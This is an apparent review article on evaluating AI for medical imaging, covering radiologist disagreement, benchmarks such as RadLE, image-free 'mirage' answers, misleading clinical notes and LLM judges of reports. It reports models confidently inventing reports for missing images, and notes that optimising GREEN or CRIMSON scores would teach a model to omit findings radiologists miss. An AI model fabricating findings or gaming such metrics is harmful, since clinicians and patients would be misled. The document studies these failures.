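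In one case, six dermatologists were split mainly between hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. One AI system listed hemangioma but not melanoma among its top three diagnoses, and another listed both. If hemangioma were the only accepted answer, both systems would count as right. Under the researchers' method, the first system's list contained the leading diagnosis in 70% of the plausible versions of the reference answer, and the second system's list contained it in all of them.

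At least a quarter of the cases had substantial uncertainty about the leading diagnosis. A system's accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points depending on which plausible reference answers the researchers used, which is enough to change which of two similar systems looks better. Scoring against a single answer typically overstated performance. The results also depend on a judgement about how far to trust the dermatologists, so Stutz and colleagues report them for a range of trust levels.

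Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, use a simpler approach. If six of ten experts call an image abnormal, it counts as 0.6 of an abnormal image and 0.4 of a normal one when calculating the area under the ROC curve. A majority vote would treat that image the same as one that all ten called abnormal. On two collections of chest X-rays, this weighting changed which model ranked first for several findings. The rankings were also more stable when the researchers resampled the experts' opinions. The researchers urge dataset creators to publish every expert's label so that others can try different methods later.

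Most medical datasets have too few readers per image to measure the spread of opinion well. If radiologists in general are evenly split on an image, a panel of three will still be unanimous 25% of the time. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, studied a language task with 100 opinions per item. About ten opinions per item were enough to train a model to match the overall spread, but the model needed 20 to 50 to learn which items people disagreed about most. The numbers for X-rays could be quite different, but three readers are probably too few.

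### Turning "possibly" into a number

Radiology reports already express doubt in phrases such as "likely" and "cannot be excluded". In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) converted such phrases into probabilities. They collected 42 common phrases from chest X-ray reports and had four language models judge, using real sentences, which phrase in a pair expressed more certainty that a finding was present. They then ranked the phrases from these judgments with a rating system designed for competitive games. Six clinicians judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with the ranking 78% of the time on average.

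Two radiologists estimated the probabilities conveyed by the phrases at each end of the ranking, putting "less likely" at 17% and "most likely" at 84%. The researchers fitted a curve between these values to turn ranks into probabilities. They then placed 2,066 uncertain statements on this scale, comparing whole sentences to take context into account.

The resulting number estimates what a phrase conveys, which may differ from how often the finding is present. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) compared radiologists' wording with CT results in 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports. Findings described with words like "possibly" were present more often than the wording implied, and those described as "likely" were present less often. These patterns also varied between radiologists, so one conversion table will not suit them all.

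Radiologists can also disagree without hedging. In the data from Rabaey and colleagues, 49% of statements about pneumonia were uncertain, but just 2% of those about an enlarged heart were. Yet the radiologists in Duggan's study often disagreed about enlarged hearts. Two radiologists can both be sure and still contradict each other if they define "enlarged" differently.

### Matching the method to the disagreement

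Asking what would end the disagreement helps in choosing a reference answer. More information would settle many disputes about what is physically there. Duggan and colleagues suggest counting a fracture as present if any reader reports it, because readers who miss a fracture usually accept it once a colleague points it out. This rule would work less well for findings that readers often imagine. Having more radiologists look at the same image may not settle a dispute about the cause of a hazy patch, but another scan or the patient's later history might. Until that information is available, the reference answer should be a probability, taken from a vote weighted by each reader's accuracy if there is good evidence of it.

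When a category is vague, no scan can show where it begins. Duggan and colleagues asked only about "at least moderate" edema because readers had disagreed heavily over mild cases in early tests, but agreement was still poor. Ideally, researchers should agree on a definition before anyone reads the images, such as a fixed ratio of heart width to chest width for an enlarged heart, or record the measurement itself. Weighting readers by accuracy is a poor choice here because it would treat a radiologist with a stricter definition as one who misses disease. If nobody can agree on a definition, researchers should keep the spread of opinions and not mark a model wrong for using a common definition.

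Readers may also agree about the evidence but use different decision thresholds because they disagree about how serious a mistake would be. The result of a majority vote would then depend on how many cautious readers happened to be on the panel. Asking each reader for a probability separates their judgment of the evidence from their choice of threshold. The hospital or screening programme can then choose one threshold openly and apply it to everyone, including the model. Raykar and colleagues' method allows the same choice, because moving the cutoff on its estimated probabilities produces a reference with higher sensitivity or higher specificity.

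A panel can't tell from yes-or-no votes which of these problems it has. It can find out by having each reader mark the location of the finding, give any relevant measurement, estimate a probability and only then decide. If one reader marks a rib that the others left blank, the readers need to look again. If they all measure the heart at the same width but only some call it enlarged, they need a definition. If they estimate the same probability but decide differently, someone responsible for the patients has to set the threshold.

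## Vision-language models as image readers

A panel can ask its radiologists for a probability before asking for a decision, and older AI systems for X-rays gave answers in much the same form. CheXpert, the model in Agarwal's experiment, gave one probability for each finding, so a hospital could try different cutoffs and pick one. A vision-language model writes sentences instead, usually with no cutoff to adjust, so the reader can't see whether "no pneumothorax" was a close call.

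The answer may also contain many claims, some right and some wrong. As with radiologists' disagreements, the error rate will be much higher per report than per statement.

A model's answers can also change with the wording of the question. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave each model four prompts with the same meaning and measured how well its answers agreed, using a version of kappa for more than two readers. Kappa was 0.75 for GPT-5 but only 0.05 for Janus-Pro, a weaker open model. A hospital can use the same wording every time, but its test results then apply only to that wording.

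Vision-language models can also give reasons for their answers, which CheXpert could not, but the reasons may be wrong even when the answer is right. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, cite an evaluation of GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model, on clinical image challenges. The model gave flawed reasoning for more than a third of its correct answers, most often about what the image showed.

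### Radiology's Last Exam

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) is a test of difficult diagnoses from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. The first version had 50 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, which the lab keeps private. In September 2025, board-certified radiologists diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, trainees 45%, and the best AI model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025) reported that Google's new model scored 51%.

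Gemini's lead over the trainees was three cases out of 50. When the lab ran the model three more times through its programming interface, it scored 59%, 52% and 60%, so the best and worst of these runs differed by four cases. The improvement on GPT-5 is more convincing. In one case of appendicitis, GPT-5 had failed to find the appendix and offered two other bowel diseases as possible diagnoses, while Gemini located the appendix, described the swelling and gave the correct diagnosis.

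The second version, published by July 2026, has 200 new or revised cases. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each reader gives a diagnosis, rates its confidence from 0 to 4, and may answer "I don't know". A confident correct diagnosis earns full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

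On this scale, a reader who answered every case with full confidence would need to be right about 75% of the time to score 988.7, roughly half marks, and about 69% of the time to score 758. Answering "I don't know" can raise a score substantially. At ten points a case, a model that is right on 120 cases and confidently wrong on 80 scores 400. If it had answered "I don't know" on 60 of the 80 cases it got wrong, it would have scored 1,000 with the same number of correct diagnoses.

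Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models and came close to the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at identifying which cases to hand to a person. Many of the open models and medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. These scores are from mid-2026. Newer models have come out since, and the lab plans to keep adding models.

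The scoring rule assumes that a confident misdiagnosis does as much harm as a correct diagnosis does good, so a confident answer raises a model's score on average whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a confident misdiagnosis does three times as much harm, a model should answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right, and the ranking of the 16 models might change.

### High scores without an image

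A model can do well on many tests of image reading without seeing the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray, but attached no image. They counted a response as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time.

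GPT-5 wrote a full report of a normal chest X-ray when it had been given no image. Gemini 3 Pro, asked repeatedly to diagnose five kinds of medical image that were also missing, tended to report disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. The models noticed a missing image more often in their ordinary chat apps, but not if the prompt stated that there was an attachment. If an upload fails inside a hospital's software, the radiologist may therefore get a convincing draft report that isn't based on the patient's scan.

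The researchers then ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without them. Part of this is luck, since a model that scores 80% on yes-or-no questions with images would still score 50% by guessing at random, which is 62.5% of its original accuracy.

The average also obscures a difference between models. Asadi and colleagues' counts for three of the benchmarks imply that, without images, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 63–75% of their accuracy, but Gemini 3 Pro kept only 47–55%. On one set of medical exam questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% without images and 78% with them. The images therefore contributed slightly more than half of its score, although the paper states that they contributed less than half for every model and benchmark.

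Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On test questions it had not seen, the model beat all the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions and answer options must contain patterns that give away many of the answers, so a model could top this benchmark without being able to read X-rays. The result does not show whether the model or the radiologists are better at reading X-rays, because the radiologists had not studied 100,000 of these questions.

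Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. On three benchmarks, this left about a quarter of the questions, and the models' ranking changed on two of them. On a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

That drop exaggerates the problem. If three models guess at random among five options, at least one will be right on 49% of the questions, so the method would discard about half of even a sound test. It also keeps the questions that models get wrong when guessing from the text, which may explain why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. The cleaned test is useful for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning, as the researchers intended, but its scores mean little on their own.

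None of this proves that a model ignores an X-ray when it has one, because a model that can guess some answers without the image may still use it. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

### Swapping the X-ray

Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether models use the image they are given by keeping each yes-or-no question fixed and swapping the X-ray for another patient's. The right answer stays the same if both patients have the finding or neither does, and reverses if only one has it. A perfect reader would keep every correct answer in the first case and change every one in the second. The researchers tested eight openly available systems, six of which appear below.

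| System | Accuracy on all questions | Correct answers kept when the right answer stayed the same | Correct answers changed when the right answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B (medical) | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (sees no image) | 55.3% | 100% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B (medical) | 47.9% | 100% | 0% |
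| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% |

Gemma, Qwen and the smaller MedGemma clearly use the image, since they change many more answers when the right answer reverses than when it stays the same. But they keep about half of their correct answers after those answers become wrong. LLaVA-Med receives the image but answers yes to every question. Mistral changes its answers about as often when it shouldn't as when it should.

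The text-only model outscored both LLaVA-Med and Mistral. It scored 92% on 452 questions where the finding was always present, because it answers yes to nearly every question. On a separate set of 200 X-rays, half with the finding and half without, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50–73%. The systems that used the image wrongly reported the finding on 40–49% of the X-rays without it, so a test containing only abnormal X-rays would not have revealed their main weakness.

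Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the part of the X-ray that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. On 100 abnormal X-rays, this changed 21–28% of the correct answers from Gemma, Qwen and the smaller MedGemma. Those rates fall between those of two radiologists given the same blacked-out X-rays, who changed 38% and 13% of their correct answers. Signs of disease often extend beyond the box, so an answer that stays the same after the blackout may still come from the image. The swaps are therefore the better test. They also need only X-rays with a known answer for the finding, not marked regions, so a hospital could run them on any model it is considering. Commercial models might do better than these open ones.

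A benchmark score is better grounds for rejecting a model than for approving one. A model that does badly on fair questions when given the image is a poor reader, at least under those conditions. A high score is good evidence of image reading only if removing the images lowers the score to chance and swapping them changes the answers to match the new images.

### When the text contradicts the image

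In a hospital, a model may receive the patient's history, old reports and a clinician's preliminary note along with the X-ray. Restrepo and colleagues tested what happens when this text is wrong, using models to classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. With matching text, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time. When the researchers substituted text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, its accuracy fell to 18%. When they kept the original text and instead substituted an X-ray from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, its accuracy was almost unchanged, at 82%. Gemini 3 Pro's results were almost identical.

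GPT-5 also scored 83% from the text alone and 67% from the image alone. Given those abilities, relying on the text is not foolish. If the text and the model's own reading err independently and then conflict, the text is right with probability

(0.83 × 0.33) / (0.83 × 0.33 + 0.17 × 0.67) ≈ 71%.

The substituted text in the experiment was always wrong, though, so the result shows what can happen when software attaches the wrong patient's notes, not that the model would do better in ordinary work by ignoring the notes. Merely irrelevant text did little harm to the strongest models. Adding five unrelated reports, such as one on a knee X-ray, lowered GPT-5's accuracy only from 86% to 84%.

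In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) avoided part of this difficulty by counting only cases that a model had first answered correctly from the image alone. A radiologist prepared 240 chest X-rays, each with a true finding and a plausible false one, and the models chose from 12 labels. When given a preliminary note pointing to the false finding, the ten models switched from correct to wrong answers in an average of 78% of these cases. The table shows accuracy on all 240 cases for the three commercial models.

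| Model | X-ray alone | With a correct note | With a misleading note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 71% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 69% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 66% | 12% |

Misleading visual material, such as another patient's earlier X-ray or an arrow pointing to the wrong place, also changed many answers. But only 18% of those changed answers matched the false finding, compared with 75% when the misleading material was text. Text seems to steer models towards a particular wrong answer, while visual material mostly makes their answers less stable.

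The models were weak readers to begin with. Random guessing among 12 labels would score 8%, so some of their correct answers were probably lucky, and almost any change might have made the models get those wrong. Lee and colleagues also gave the models no way to decline to answer. Wrong suggestions also misled radiologists, even the most experienced ones, in Dratsch's mammography experiment.

One remedy is to have the model describe the image before it sees the text, much as some screening programmes hide the first reader's decision from the second. Lai and Huang (2026) tried this in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, using synthetic images of strange scenes paired with false captions. The model first described the image without the caption, then compared its description with the caption and favoured the description if it had been confident in it. GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 8% to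 84%.

The gain was much smaller, from 68% to 85%, on 100 of these images when a different AI model wrote new false captions. One version of Qwen3 did worse with the two steps than without them (68% against 78%). All the captions in these comparisons were false, so any method that discounts text would score better. A radiology department would also need to check that the model still benefits from correct notes, since most notes are correct.

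### Training a model to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the right answer. The most that a model can lose by ignoring the image is the information the image adds once the question is known:

*H*(answer | question) − *H*(answer | question, image).

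Here *H* measures uncertainty about the answer. If 95% of the X-rays in the training data show no pneumothorax, a model that ignores the images and gives "no" a probability of 95% has only 0.29 bits of uncertainty per question, so using the image can reduce its uncertainty by at most that much. If half the X-rays show one, the maximum reduction is 1 bit. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the model gets no training in how to handle them.

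Ahmed and colleagues therefore showed models each training question with four images: the right one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same type and a wrong one of a different type. They trained the models to answer when given the right image and decline otherwise. The rate of mirages on blank or wrong images fell from 45–88% before this training to 3–18% after it. Blank images no longer produced any mirages. Most of the remaining failures involved a wrong image of the same type, such as another patient's chest X-ray, which is also the kind of wrong image a hospital's software is most likely to supply.

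But the trained models also sometimes declined valid images. In four training runs of one model, the rate ranged from 3.5% to 25%. If one request in 1,000 has a missing or wrong image, the model would refuse between 35 and 250 good images for every bad one it could catch. Ordinary software can detect a blank file or a mismatched patient number without refusing any good images.

This training also does not teach a model to recognise a contested case, because the model learns to decline only when the image is unrelated to the question. An image with a blurred shadow that a panel of radiologists disagrees about is still relevant, and declining to answer requires the kind of judgement that the second version of RadLE tries to reward.

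### Confidence and written reasons

A supervisor might accept a model's confident answers and send the rest to a radiologist. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. *Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured a model's confidence from the probability it gave to "yes" or "no" as the first word of its answer. On 864 X-rays, half of them with a pneumothorax, MedGemma had an average confidence of 99.2% but was right 66.3% of the time. It missed 62% of the pneumothoraces. Checking only its low-confidence answers would have caught few of these misses, because it gave very few such answers. Another medical model, Lingshu, was better calibrated, with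 84.1% confidence and 76.7% accuracy.

A model's confidence can be far too high overall and still be useful if it is slightly lower when the model is wrong. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, the systems' average confidence in their wrong answers ranged from 81% to 98%. Yet for the systems that used the image, the probability of "yes" separated X-rays with a finding from those without it moderately well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.66–0.76. A supervisor with enough known answers could work out how often a given model is right about a given finding when it states 98% confidence. The supervisor would need to check this again after every update, as the London screening sites found with their thresholds.

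A model can be highly confident in an answer that did not come from the image, for example when it says yes by default. Gemma's average confidence was 97.9% in correct answers that changed when the researchers blacked out the marked region, and 99.7% in correct answers that did not change. The gap was wider for Qwen, at 82.3% and 93.5%.

Written reasons have the same weakness. Asadi and colleagues found that the explanations models gave for missing images looked no different from those they gave for real ones. Reasons are still useful as a list of things to check. If a model reports a fracture and gives its location, a radiologist can look there, and finding nothing is good evidence of a mistake. A plausible explanation is weak evidence until someone has compared it with the image. The radiologist's skill probably matters here. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM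 collaboration* describes a Korean study of ten readers and 100 chest cases. The researchers suggest that expertise may protect against persuasive but wrong explanations.

Developers can also train models to state their confidence in words or numbers as part of a report. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a method that does this for the whole report or for each sentence. In a small test, the researchers compared the whole-report confidence figures with three raters' judgements on 50 reports. Confidence for each sentence would let a radiologist start with the most doubtful claims in a draft, but it would not help with a nodule that the draft leaves out.

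## Automated judges of answers about images

A judge that compares an AI draft with a radiologist's report can detect that the draft left out a nodule, but only if the radiologist reported it. Other judges evaluate the draft against the image itself, and the two designs tend to fail in different ways.

| | Judge that compares reports | Judge that reads the image |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The AI's report and a radiologist's reference report | The image, the question and the AI's answer |
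| Prompt | List what the two reports share and where they differ | Score the answer, or choose the better of two |
| Verdict | Counts of errors, usually turned into one score | A score, a choice or a ranking |
| Typical failure | Marks correct findings as false if the reference omits them | Misreads the image, or accepts a plausible false claim about it |

Developers can also give the judge access to both a reference answer and the image. In *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark of questions about life-science images, the judge compares each answer with a known correct one and receives the image only if the text isn't enough to determine whether they match. The judge received the image for well under 1% of verdicts, typically because one answer named a sample and the other gave its lane number in the image.

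### How report-scoring judges count errors

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports and then trained a smaller model on its answers. The resulting judge counts the findings on which two reports match and looks for six kinds of error: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not mention, and a missing comparison. It also decides whether each error is clinically significant. The score is

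GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors),

or 0 if nothing matches. A report with four matches and one significant error scores 0.8, whether the error is a missed pneumothorax or a nodule placed in the wrong lung.

Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, weight findings by how much they matter. Their judge ignores normal findings and gives each abnormal one a weight of 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it would change the patient's care but is not urgent, 0.25 if it is minor but worth recording, and 0 if it is harmless or expected. The patient's age can change the weight. Calcium in the aorta counts for nothing at 75 but may count for 0.5 at 25. The basic score is

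(credit for matched findings − weight of false findings) / total weight of the reference findings.

A matched finding receives its full weight, or less if an important detail in the report is wrong, such as the side of the body. A perfect report scores 1. A report that describes everything as normal scores 0 if the reference contains findings that carry weight. Another formula keeps negative scores above −1.

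*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler method, VERT, in which the model produces the same error counts as in GREEN but also gives an overall accuracy score directly. That score can reflect things a fixed formula leaves out, but nobody can check how the model weighted them.

A single score also doesn't show what went wrong. *CLEAR* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead produces a table covering 13 conditions. For each condition the AI's report correctly identifies, the judge checks whether the report agrees with the reference on five details, including severity, location and recommended follow-up. This is more useful to a developer trying to fix a model, but it doesn't count errors outside the 13 conditions.

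### When the reference report is incomplete

GREEN and CRIMSON both treat a finding as false if it is absent from the reference report, even if the image shows it. Suppose an X-ray shows a moderate pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and a nodule. The radiologist who wrote the reference reported the effusion but overlooked the nodule. Model A reports both findings, and model B reports only the effusion. CRIMSON gives each finding a weight of 0.5.

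| | GREEN | CRIMSON |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, scored against the radiologist's report | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model B, scored against the radiologist's report | 1 | 1 |
| Model A, scored against a complete report | 1 | 1 |
| Model B, scored against a complete report | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Model A reported a nodule that the radiologist missed, yet its CRIMSON score is no better than that of a report calling the whole X-ray normal. If the missed finding had been urgent, model A would have scored −0.33 for reporting it. Weighting by severity therefore increases the penalty for correctly reporting the most serious findings that radiologists miss. Training a model to maximise either score would teach it to leave out whatever radiologists tend to miss.

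The wording of a complete reference can also change the score. *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite reference reports in 12 ways, such as condensing the normal findings or using different terms. Radiologists checked 480 of the rewritten reports against the originals and found that only six differed in a way that could affect treatment.

In one case, the AI's report missed a granuloma (a small, usually harmless lump of scar-like tissue) but agreed with the reference about what was normal. GREEN scored it 0.833, as five matches and one error would produce. When the normal findings in the reference were condensed, GREEN found no matches and scored the same report 0.

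CRIMSON was the most stable judge in these tests, partly because it ignores normal findings. But this also means its score can depend on a single decision. If the granuloma was the only abnormality in that case, CRIMSON's formula would give the report 1 if the judge rated the granuloma harmless and 0 if it gave the granuloma any weight.

Rewriting the references also changed which models looked best. On RadCliQ-v1, an older composite measure, the model Libra clearly outperformed the model CheXOne against the original references. Across the 12 rewritings, Libra led in two, tied in four and lost in six. Jeong and colleagues therefore recommend that a hospital choosing between models score them against reports written in its own style.

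### Agreement across scan types

Researchers developed most of these judges on chest X-rays. Bologna and colleagues compared five of them on two sets of reports that radiologists had already assessed. The first set has three candidate reports for each of 148 chest X-rays, with radiologists' counts of the errors in each report. The second has 444 test reports, each with an expert's score from 0 to 5, and covers nine types of imaging and 22 parts of the body.

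The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of report pairs that the judge and the radiologists rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A tau of 0 means no agreement beyond chance, and 0.45 means they rank about 72% of pairs in the same order. The table gives results for each judging method run on two language models. The methods include RadFact, which checks whether one report supports each statement in the other, and FineRadScore, which corrects a report line by line and rates the severity of each correction.

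| Judge | Chest X-rays, GPT-4.1 mini | Chest X-rays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mixed scans, GPT-4.1 mini | Mixed scans, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| GREEN | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| RadFact | 0.30 | not tested | 0.31 | not tested |
| CRIMSON | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| FineRadScore | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

VERT's lead over GREEN is small here, and VERT is the researchers' own method. In a separate comparison, they chose the prompt on half of the reports and tested it on the other half. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, VERT scored 0.46 on the mixed scans in that test and GREEN scored 0.37. VERT's agreement was 0.56 for CT, 0.53 for X-rays, 0.46 for MRI and 0.36 for CT scans of blood vessels. Each scan type had fewer than 90 reports, so chance may explain some of the differences.

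CRIMSON's low figures are surprising, because Baharoon and colleagues measured a tau of 0.61–0.71 against the error counts of six radiologists. They used a stronger model, GPT-5.2, and a different set of reports. CRIMSON's severity rules are for chest X-rays, which could explain a poor result on other scans but not on the chest X-rays in the table.

The kind of human rating also matters. With GPT-4.1 mini, GREEN's plain error count had a tau of 0.56 on the chest X-rays, where radiologists had counted errors, but only 0.20 on the mixed scans, where experts had given an overall score. Agreement on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to agreement on another. Training a judge on local ratings doesn't remove the problem. A model that Bologna and colleagues trained on the mixed scans reached 0.58 on those scans but only 0.19 on the chest X-rays.

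When the researchers introduced one to three errors into a report, the judges found most of the false findings, but all of them undercounted missing findings when there was more than one. A supervisor who relied on these counts would underestimate how much disease a model leaves out.

### Judges that read the image

A judge that reads the image needs no reference report, so it can in principle detect a finding that both the radiologist and the model left out. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, built one for chest X-rays. It works in three steps:

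1. A vision-language model answers two opposite questions about each of 69 findings: whether it is present, and whether the chest is free of it. The two answers combine into a probability. A model that says yes to everything, as LLaVA-Med did when researchers swapped its X-rays, ends up at 50% instead of reporting every finding.
2. A second model describes the image five times without any prompting about particular findings. If four of the five descriptions mention a finding, its probability becomes at least 80%.
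3. A language model sorts the report's claims. A finding that the report calls present earns its probability minus 0.75, one that it calls absent earns 0.25 minus the probability, and one that it doesn't mention earns nothing.

RadRef's final score gives more weight to findings that are relevant to the reason for the scan, and very little to those with a probability near 50%. This is a sensible way to treat contested findings only if the model is unsure about them. RadRef gets its probabilities from a version of MedGemma, the model family that includes the one that was so overconfident about pneumothorax.

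On 50 cases that six radiologists had assessed, excluding ties, RadRef ranked 73% of pairs of reports in the same order as the radiologists did, and GREEN, which had the advantage of a reference report, did so for 74%. RadRef gave different scores to only 62% of the pairs. If a tie counts as half right, its agreement falls to 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Misreading the image or deferring to the text

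An automated judge may accept a false claim about an image because it misreads the image, or it may read the image correctly and accept the claim anyway. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two failures and calls both *perceptual judgment bias*.

The researchers took correct answers to questions about everyday images and charts, and made a copy of each that was just as fluent but contained a false visual detail, such as a wrong colour or number of objects. They counted an error when a judge failed to score the correct answer higher, then asked the same judge about the detail directly. They attributed the error to misreading the image if the judge got this wrong too, and to anchoring on the text of the answer if it got it right.

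| Judge | Correct verdicts | Errors from misreading | Errors despite a correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

More than half of each judge's errors occurred even though the judge had read the image correctly. The true share may be lower, since a judge can answer the direct question correctly by guessing. Even so, these errors resemble those of clinicians who looked at a lung nodule for a long time and did not report it, because better eyesight alone would not have prevented either kind of error.

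The first two judges did much better when the false answer also contained bad reasoning, giving more than 80% correct verdicts. A test that uses badly argued wrong answers could therefore make a judge look much better at checking images than it is. Park and colleagues trained the third judge to rank a correct answer above one with only a visual error, and to rank an answer with both visual and reasoning errors last. This roughly halved the errors made despite a correct reading, compared with the Flex-Judge model.

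Another remedy is to make the judge check the image step by step before giving a verdict. In *MJ1* (2026), this raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on a test of image editing and 1.7 points on one of visual reasoning. These gains are modest, given that leading models from late 2025 scored only 70–76% on the benchmark. Hiding the answer until the judge has described the image, as Lai and Huang did with false captions, might reduce anchoring further.

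### Checking a report against image scores

*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) splits error detection between two models. An image classifier scores nine findings, and a small language model called RAD-LINTER compares the scores with the report. RAD-LINTER does not receive the X-ray itself, but a radiologist can see which score led to a warning.

The researchers designed their test so that a checker could not succeed by using only the report or only the scores. They paired two reports with two sets of scores, as in this example about atelectasis:

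| | High score for atelectasis | Low score for atelectasis |
|---|---|---|
| Report says there is none | Conflict | No conflict |
| Report says it is present | No conflict | Conflict |

A checker that ignores the scores must give the same answer across each row, and one that ignores the report must give the same answer down each column, so each will be right half the time.

After training on 1,816 examples, RAD-LINTER classified 98.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a program that used keywords and rules. On a second test, which included reports that two automatic labelling systems interpreted differently, RAD-LINTER scored 93.4% and the program scored 75.3%. Without this training, the same language model scored 52.7% on the first test and 50.8% on the second, little better than guessing.

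On the first test, the untrained model flagged 224 of the 262 pairs with a conflict (85%), but it also flagged 210 of the 262 pairs without one (80%). A supervisor who tried it only on pairs with conflicts would see a sensitivity of 85% and might not notice that it flagged most pairs, with or without a conflict. The researchers tested only one small model, and a larger one might do better without training.

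RAD-LINTER's 98.5% comes from a test that paired reports with classifier scores from different patients and used an automatic system to decide which pairs conflicted. It therefore doesn't measure how often the checker catches radiologists' errors. If the classifier gives a high score to a harmless shadow, the checker will be marked right for flagging a correct report. The main finding in each test also had a high or low score, never an intermediate one, so the results provide little evidence about contested cases. As a next step, Cheng and colleagues propose having radiologists judge flags when each X-ray is paired with its own report.

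### Testing whether a verdict depends on the image

In the *Mirage* study, models did well on image benchmarks without the images. A judge could likewise do well using only the text. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tested nine judges for grounding on charts, optical illusions and diagrams.

Suppose a bar in a chart reaches 40, and an explanation wrongly says 60. A judge should reject the explanation. The researchers then edit the image so that the bar reaches 60 and leave the explanation unchanged, so the right verdict flips. Some judges may change their verdict after any change to the image file, so the researchers also re-save the image without changing its content. The first measure is the Verdict Grounding Score:

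VGS = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after re-saving.

A judge that ignores the image scores 0, and one that always follows it scores 1.

The second test uses only the unedited image. The judge scores a correct explanation and a copy with one inserted visual error, such as the bar of 60. The grounded-error detection rate is

GEDR = share of cases in which the correct explanation gets the higher score.

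If the wording doesn't indicate which explanation is better, a judge that ignores the image should score at most 0.5 on average, and less if it often rates both equally. The table shows each judge's average across four datasets.

| Judge | VGS | GEDR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 |
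| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| InternVL3 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | −0.01 | 0.48 |

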